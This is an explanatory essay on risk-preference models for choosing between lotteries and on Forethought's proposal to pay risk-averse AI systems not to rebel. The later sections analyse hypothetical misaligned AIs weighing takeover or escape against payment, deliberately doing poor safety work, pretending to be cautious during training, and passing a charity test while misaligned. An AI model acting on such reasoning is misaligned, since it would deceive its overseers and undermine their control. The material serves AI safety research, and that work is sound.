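The agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. This cycle arises because Y's score depends on the alternative. When the agent compares Y with Z, the aspiration is $70, based on Y, and Y always reaches it, but when the agent compares Y with X, the aspiration is $100 and Y falls short half the time.

If the agent owns X, it will pay $1 to exchange it for Z, $1 to exchange Z for Y, and $1 to exchange Y for X. Each exchange still looks worthwhile after the fee, but the agent ends with $97 instead of $100.

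When all three options are available, the aspiration is $100 and the agent picks Z. Removing X makes it switch to Y, even though it had not chosen X. No model that gives each lottery one fixed score can reproduce this behaviour, however many dimensions go into the score. Language models show a related effect when a dominated option is added.

A fixed aspiration would remove the cycle, because each option would keep the same score in every comparison. Someone who wants to describe how people choose might keep the cycle, since people's valuations do seem to depend on the menu. Such a theory is testable only if it specifies in advance how the menu determines the aspiration, as the rule here does.

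### Does an attitude to risk carry over to new situations?

A model that describes an agent's lottery choices well may not describe its choices in other settings. The evidence for people is mixed. The students in León and Gambara's study were fairly consistent from one set of lotteries to another, but Renato Frey and colleagues found that results from behavioural tasks agreed only weakly with one another and with reports of real activities. Risk attitudes seem to carry over best between tasks of the same kind.

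Which of two people appears more willing to take risks can depend on whether a game involves skill or chance. In David McClelland's ring-toss game, people with a strong drive to succeed tended to choose middling distances. But Lopes reports that in games of pure chance, children with such a drive preferred the safest bets, while those with a weak drive tended to like long shots. Someone who saw only the ring-toss game might therefore misjudge who would gamble in a casino.

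One explanation is that a player in a game of skill gets satisfaction from succeeding at something difficult. If p is the chance of success and the satisfaction of succeeding is worth 1 − p, the average satisfaction is p(1 − p), which is highest when p is one half. A player who maximises that average has no taste for risk itself and no reason to act the same way in a lottery, where winning takes no skill. On this explanation, her preferences remain stable, but describing the options by distance or odds leaves out part of what she values.

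How people feel before they learn the outcome can also affect their choices. Lopes describes a traveller who pays extra to avoid worrying about a $1,000 charge on a rental car, then drives to a casino to enjoy the uncertainty of gambling. Utility curvature and probability weights apply to outcomes and their probabilities, so they leave out the worry and excitement people feel while waiting.

People may also differ in which dimensions matter to them. Nearly half of the participants in Lopes and Schneider's experiment did not respond to a change in the aspiration level, so a model would need a parameter for how much each person cares about reaching it.

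### Caution and recklessness without a taste for risk

An agent can appear to have an attitude to risk when its designer gave it none. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, analyse an agent that maximises its total reward over a fixed number of rounds. Rewards add to its budget and losses reduce it. If the budget reaches zero, the agent must stop. The value of an action is therefore

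average immediate reward, with losses capped at the budget + average future reward from the cases in which the agent survives.

The cap encourages risk-taking because the agent never loses more than it has, but the future reward encourages caution because an agent that has to stop earns nothing more.

In one example, an AI assistant tries to satisfy a user who will leave if accumulated satisfaction runs out. Asking for more detail adds 1 unit of satisfaction for certain. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of adding 10 units and a 10% chance of losing 20. A very detailed answer has a 95% chance of adding 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The average gains are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best when satisfaction is plentiful. If only 10 units and one round remain, no loss can exceed 10, so the averages become 1, 8 and 9, and the assistant gives the very detailed answer. If satisfaction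 is low but many rounds remain, the assistant asks for more detail, because it would lose all later rewards if the user left.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove general versions of these results. A sufficiently large budget makes the agent risk-neutral. With a small budget, it favours survival when enough rounds remain and takes risks near the end. They call these patterns of choice "risk-averse" and "risk-seeking", but note that the terms do not refer to the curvature of a utility function, since the agent values total reward linearly throughout. An analyst who fitted a curved utility function to one action at a time could find the same agent cautious, reckless or neutral, depending only on its budget and the time left.

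They also put a simple version to five language models. A player starts with $1 and in each round chooses between a silver coin, which always pays $1, and a golden coin, which is equally likely to win or lose $10. The game stops if the player runs out of money. If debts do not count, starting with the golden coin in a three-round game gives an expected final wealth of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for the silver coin. In a ten-round game, the silver coin is better, with $11 compared with $10 for the golden coin.

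All five models chose the silver coin in the ten-round game. In the three-round game, the reasoning models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7 chose the golden coin when they could reason at length but the silver coin when the prompt told them to reason as little as possible. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which do not reason at length before answering, also chose the silver coin. Jarne Ornia and colleagues present this as an illustration, not as statistical evidence.

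The silver choices may not show caution. A model with no aversion to risk would also choose silver if it compared only the average payoffs of one flip, $1 and $0. The prompt was also ambiguous about whether a player who loses the first flip still owes the other $9. If the player does, silver is also the better choice in the three-round game.

Increasing the possible loss will not make such an agent take fewer risks if it cannot pay the loss. In the last round, a player with $1 does equally well from the golden coin whether the possible loss is $10 or $1,000. The designer would instead have to improve the safe option by paying more than $4.50 for the silver coin. A designer who mistakes the behaviour for a taste for risk could end up increasing the loss to no effect.

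People in difficulty may act for similar reasons. Lopes cites Edward Bowman's finding that economically troubled firms often take greater risks than sound ones. She attributes this to necessity, although the owners' limited liability for a firm's debts could produce the same pattern.

Agents may still have stable preferences despite these results. In the coin game, the rule of maximising expected final wealth describes the agent completely once the analyst knows the budget, the number of rounds and how debts are treated. A fixed pair of risk parameters fails because it leaves out these facts. Researchers testing an AI agent should therefore state them in the prompt and vary them separately.

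### More dimensions or better predictions?

A modeller could respond to each failure described here by adding another parameter, such as skewness, a second target or a rule for moving the target. But a model with all of them would fit both random errors and real preferences. The Bayesian information criterion penalises a target with an adjustable position and strength as much as a two-parameter weighting function, by about 4.6 units of log-likelihood for a person who makes 100 choices. Raising the predicted probability of the option the person chose from 50% to 90% gains about 0.59 units, so the target must do this for at least eight choices to outweigh the penalty. With only three or four lotteries near the target, a modeller could miss a real effect or mistake a few random errors for one.

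Adding parameters has not always helped. When Harrison and Swarthout fitted models to each undergraduate separately, cumulative prospect theory rarely improved on simpler theories. Even rank-dependent utility may be more flexible than necessary. Wakker cites two studies in which people departed from linear probability weighting mainly when an outcome was certain or impossible, although another study found departures across the whole range of probabilities. If the departures are confined to these extremes, a single parameter for the appeal of certainty might capture most of what a flexible curve does.

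A modeller can limit overfitting by adding a dimension only when it predicts something the simpler model cannot. Sensitivity to skewness should change choices between mirror-image lotteries, a fixed target should produce a jump at the same amount in many lotteries, and a moving target should produce preference reversals when options are removed from the menu. If the predicted pattern appears in held-out choices, the extra parameter is worth keeping.

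With language models, overfitting to the details of a prompt is a greater danger than having too little data. Rewording a question changed some language models' estimated risk aversion several-fold, so researchers who fit a flexible risk model to a single wording could mistake an effect of that wording for a preference. They should therefore test the fitted model on wordings, stake sizes and kinds of decision that were left out of the fitting entirely, as well as on new lotteries.

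## What each model predicts when an AI is offered a sure payment instead of a gamble

The philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill wrote Forethought's proposal to train risk-averse AI systems. The proposal depends on predicting whether a misaligned system, one whose goals differ from those its developers intended, would accept a modest payment instead of making a risky bid for power. Nobody can safely test this by giving a system the real choice, and the prediction depends on which model describes the system's attitude to risk.

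### Paying an AI not to rebel

Suppose a misaligned system wants to make paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of seizing all the universe's resources. If it fails, it gets nothing. If its developers offer nothing for cooperation, it has little to lose by trying. If it is risk-neutral about resources, they would have to offer it more than half the universe to cooperate. Forethought sees three problems with such an offer: the developers would give away too much, the system might gain the means to seize the rest, and it would have little reason to believe the offer.

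A system whose utility levels off is much cheaper to pay. Forethought's main example is

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the system's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future payments. This is constant absolute risk aversion again, with 1 added so that utility runs from 0 at no wealth towards a limit of 1. An even chance of the universe is therefore worth at most 0.5. Suppose the system gives humans only a 51% chance of keeping their promise. A promised payment of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)), which is just below 0.5 when x is $393 and just above it when x is $394. If the system discounts future payments at 10% a year, $394 is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

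For the deal to work, the system must think it is more likely to be paid than to succeed at a takeover. If it gives payment a 49% chance and takeover a 50% chance, and it would gain enough from takeover, no payment will persuade it. The proposal therefore offers little protection against a system that is nearly certain to win. Forethought hopes to make deals with weaker systems first, and to pay them to reveal their goals or do research that makes later systems safer.

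The level of risk aversion does not need to be exact. If the coefficient is 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the system is almost risk-neutral about $1,000 but would still cooperate for about $3.9 million, or roughly $1,000 a day. But too much risk aversion can lead the system to steal. Suppose it can either steal $10 with a 99% chance of success or cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. It cooperates if the coefficient is 0.01 but steals if the coefficient is 0.1.

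Payment might also stop a misaligned system from deliberately doing poor work. Suppose that completing a safety task would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. A risk-neutral system would require almost 2% of the universe to do the task, while the system in Forethought's example would do it for $1.99. If developers cannot yet judge the work, they can promise to pay once they can. A five-year delay raises the $394 to about $633.

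This argument assumes that money or computing power can buy something the system wants. Forethought recommends paying in real resources because a system that had learned to be cautious about points might still be risk-neutral about paperclips. It also assumes that the system trusts its developers. To earn that trust, developers could make public commitments, build a record of paying, or set up a charitable trust with a legal duty to fulfil reasonable requests from AI systems.

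### Salamon and Shulman's earlier version

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon described a similar bargain. A young AI system thinks that if it tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance that humans will catch it and shut it down. It could instead cooperate for a guaranteed reward. If shutdown has a utility of 0 and taking over the universe has a utility of 1, the system cooperates only if the reward has a utility above 0.8.

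Salamon considers systems that want copies of some genome, up to a limit of n. If n is small, a trillionth of the universe is enough to make n copies, so the system prefers that trillionth for certain to a 10% chance of the whole. If making n copies would take the whole universe, the system prefers the gamble. If n is far larger than that, the system may risk everything on a small chance that unknown physics gives access to vastly more resources. Salamon suggests that it might be fairly risk-averse even then, because its ability to run physics experiments would not grow in proportion to its share of the universe.

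Salamon thinks many possible AI systems may value extra resources less the more they have, even if developers don't train them to do so, as Forethought wants. Like Forethought, she thinks the bargain is limited because humans may break their promises, and because a system that becomes powerful enough will have a better chance of escaping than of getting its reward.

### The smallest acceptable payment

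Suppose an AI can choose between a sure payment and a gamble with an even chance of winning 1,000 units of some resource or nothing. The table gives the smallest sure payment it would accept under each of five models, for prizes of 1,000 and 1 million units. This comparison is the author's own illustration and does not come from any study.

| Model | Prize of 1,000 | Prize of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
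| Straight-line utility | 500 | 500,000 |
| Square-root utility | 250 | 250,000 |
| Constant absolute risk aversion of 0.01 | about 69 | about 69 |
| Straight-line utility, squared probabilities | 250 | 250,000 |
| SP/A theory (product rule), squared probabilities | 125 or the aspiration level, whichever is larger | 125,000 or the aspiration level, whichever is larger |

In the last row, the gamble on 1,000 has an SP value of 0.5² × 1,000 = 250. If the aspiration level is above zero and no higher than the prize, the gamble reaches it half the time and scores 250 × 0.5 = 125. A sure payment below the aspiration level scores zero, so the agent accepts only a payment of at least 125 that also reaches the aspiration level.

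Caution alone is not enough for the proposal to work, as the second column of payments shows. Agents with square-root utility or squared probabilities want a quarter of the prize, however large. If the prize is the universe, paying them is hardly more practical than paying a risk-neutral agent. An agent with constant absolute risk aversion still accepts a small payment because its utility function has an upper limit.

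Another reason Forethought prefers this function to rank-dependent utility is that it satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory and so avoids the usual money pumps. An AI that reflected on its preferences would therefore have less reason to abandon them. However, probability weighting could lower the payment needed. If the system in Forethought's example also squared its probabilities, it would cooperate for about $325 instead of $394.

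Constant absolute risk aversion also helps developers because the system does not become more willing to gamble as it gets richer, and a trainer can tell which gamble it should choose without knowing how much it already owns.

### What a test of curvature would miss

Suppose an AI follows the product rule with squared probabilities and an aspiration level of 600. It refuses a sure payment of 250, the gamble's value according to the SP part of its preferences. It also refuses 500, the gamble's expected value, and even 599. Making the AI more cautious about bad outcomes, by cubing probabilities instead of squaring them, lowers the gamble's score from 125 to 62.5, but the AI still accepts nothing below 600.

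A researcher who tested this AI only with small gambles would probably miss the problem. When every prize is $100 or less, no option reaches the aspiration level, so all score zero. If the AI breaks ties by SP, it accepts $25 in place of an even chance of $100, just as an agent with square-root utility would. The researcher would then estimate a square-root function and wrongly predict that a payment of 250 will secure cooperation when the prize is 1,000.

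Varying the odds on the larger prize would distinguish the two agents. If the chance of winning 1,000 is 40%, 50% or 60%, the smallest sure payment the square-root agent accepts is 160, 250 or 360 respectively, while the AI with the aspiration level requires 600 each time.

The size of the problem depends on how the AI combines its two criteria. If it adds 200 times the chance of success to SP, the gamble scores 250 + 0.5 × 200 = 350, so a sure 350 is enough even though it falls short of 600. A low target can also reduce the payment needed. An agent that cares only about its chance of reaching 100 accepts a sure 100, however large the gamble's prize. Salamon's systems accept even less, because their utility rises steadily to a limit instead of jumping there. With a limit of 100 units, an even chance of any larger prize is worth 0.5 × 100, so a sure payment of 50 is enough.

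This danger is hypothetical until someone tests AI systems for aspiration levels. If designers built an AI agent around an aspiration level, they would at least know it had one. A misaligned system could acquire one by accident if its goal required a minimum amount of resources. A critic of Forethought's proposal gave the example of a system that expects an all-out war in which the winner takes everything. Resources are almost worthless to this system until it has enough to stand a chance of winning, and very valuable around that point.

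Thornley replied that the system would be risk-averse again if it saw a fairly small chance that modest resources could do some good. But in a simple case, that chance has to be quite large. If the system thinks a few hundred dollars would have a 20% chance of achieving nearly all it wants and would otherwise achieve nothing, a sure payment of that amount is worth about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. A 50% chance of a takeover that would certainly achieve its goal is worth 0.5, so the system rebels.

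### Training with real payments

Forethought suggests several familiar ways to train risk aversion. Developers could include risk aversion in the document that describes how a system should behave, train the system on texts that portray AIs as risk-averse, or reward cautious answers to hypothetical questions. A more ambitious method uses real lotteries, in which developers offer the system $4 for sure or an even chance of $10, train it to make the choice that the target utility function recommends, and let it spend its winnings, subject to safety checks.

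Another suggestion, Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning, adds payments to the usual rewards for good work during training. The payments grow so that equal rewards add equal utility. For instance, if a system starts with no money, has the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) and gains 0.1 of utility from each success, the first success pays about $10.54 and the ninth about $69.31. Training the system to maximise its average reward then also trains it to maximise expected utility from money.

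This method can't measure a system's risk preferences when a task can only pass or fail, because the best policy is then to maximise the chance of passing, whatever those preferences are. An agent that chooses by a target would do the same. To get round this, Forethought proposes using graded rewards or letting the system bet on its own success.

Forethought is cautiously optimistic that such training can succeed. Trainers can easily calculate the right choice between two stated lotteries, but they may struggle to judge whether millions of lines of code follow an instruction. The training also doesn't have to give the system the right goals, because even a system that wants paperclips may be safe to deal with if it is cautious enough about resources.

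### Threats

The utility function 1 − e^(−0.01w) has an upper limit but no lower one, so an AI with this function cares far more about avoiding disaster than about getting rich. If it has $1,000, it will pay about $540 to remove a 1% chance of losing everything. Critics worry that such a system would be easy to coerce. For example, a foreign government might demand its secret help and threaten to destroy its data centres if it refuses.

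Thornley replied that developers have the advantage in such a contest. They can stop the system's pay if it betrays them, watch it more closely than an outsider can, and point to a record of keeping their word. The system also has to consider that the threat may be a test. One critic pointed out that this makes the developers a source of danger too, because human error or a change in politics could make the system lose everything. Over many years, that risk might add up to more than the risk of a single escape attempt. Thornley answered that the system cares very little about anything beyond its next $400 or so, which it would probably receive before any such accident. This answer is more convincing if the system spends its pay as it arrives, because a system with savings has more to protect.

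The system might also take over to prevent a disaster. Forethought argues that payment usually removes this motive, because money lets the system soften a disaster, and a very risk-averse system values that almost as much as preventing one. This defence is weaker when disasters are very unlikely to begin with. If an instruction would make a disaster 1,000 times more likely, the system would obey only if it were more than 99.9% sure it could spend its pay if that disaster happened.

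### Lost warning signs

A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover with poor odds and fail, which would give humanity a clear warning. Some critics fear that a risk-averse AI would quietly accept payments until it was strong enough to be confident of winning, or would be too cautious to accept a deal at all. Developers might also be reluctant to release a system that takes such deals and keep retraining it until it stops, which could select for systems with more dangerous motives.

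Thornley thinks that waiting for a failed takeover is too dangerous, since an AI willing to try must have a real chance of success. A failed attempt might also be ambiguous, and people could dismiss it as one company's mistake. He suggests a safer test in which someone gives the AI money, tells it to donate the money to a particular charity, and promises that nothing bad will happen if it disobeys. A misaligned but risk-averse AI should keep the money for its own goals, and anyone with access to the AI could repeat the test. The critic who raised this objection still expects a failed takeover to persuade more people, but on balance would probably prefer AIs to be risk-averse.

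An AI with an aspiration level could pass the charity test without being aligned. If it needs $1 million for its goal and cares only about reaching that sum, $1,000 is of no use to it, so it loses nothing by donating the money.

### From small stakes to enormous ones

The most serious objection is that caution learned from small gambles may not extend to a real chance of taking over. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, low-stakes training raised the share of safe choices at astronomical stakes from 2% to about 70% with the best methods. They conclude that this is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. A system with a 70% chance of choosing safely on each of ten independent occasions would choose safely on all ten only about 3% of the time.

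Dhoot and colleagues instead trained models on a written description of a risk-averse character. In two of the four models, the resulting caution carried over to new kinds of decision better than caution learned from example gambles. But Google's largest Gemma model became too cautious on every question where the target agent was close to indifferent, and all four models showed a stronger preference for immediate rewards.

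These tests use hypothetical choices, and a model may act differently if it could really take over. Forethought accepts this limitation but points out that every method of aligning AI has to rely on the same kind of extrapolation. It recommends training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000, to see whether the model stays cautious over at least that increase.

A system with large ambitions might also pretend to be cautious during training. Forethought hopes to instil risk aversion before a system can pretend, and cites an experiment in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously and describe itself as risk-averse. This suggests that a model can learn the behaviour quickly, but it does not show that an ambitious system would still be cautious when offered a real prize.
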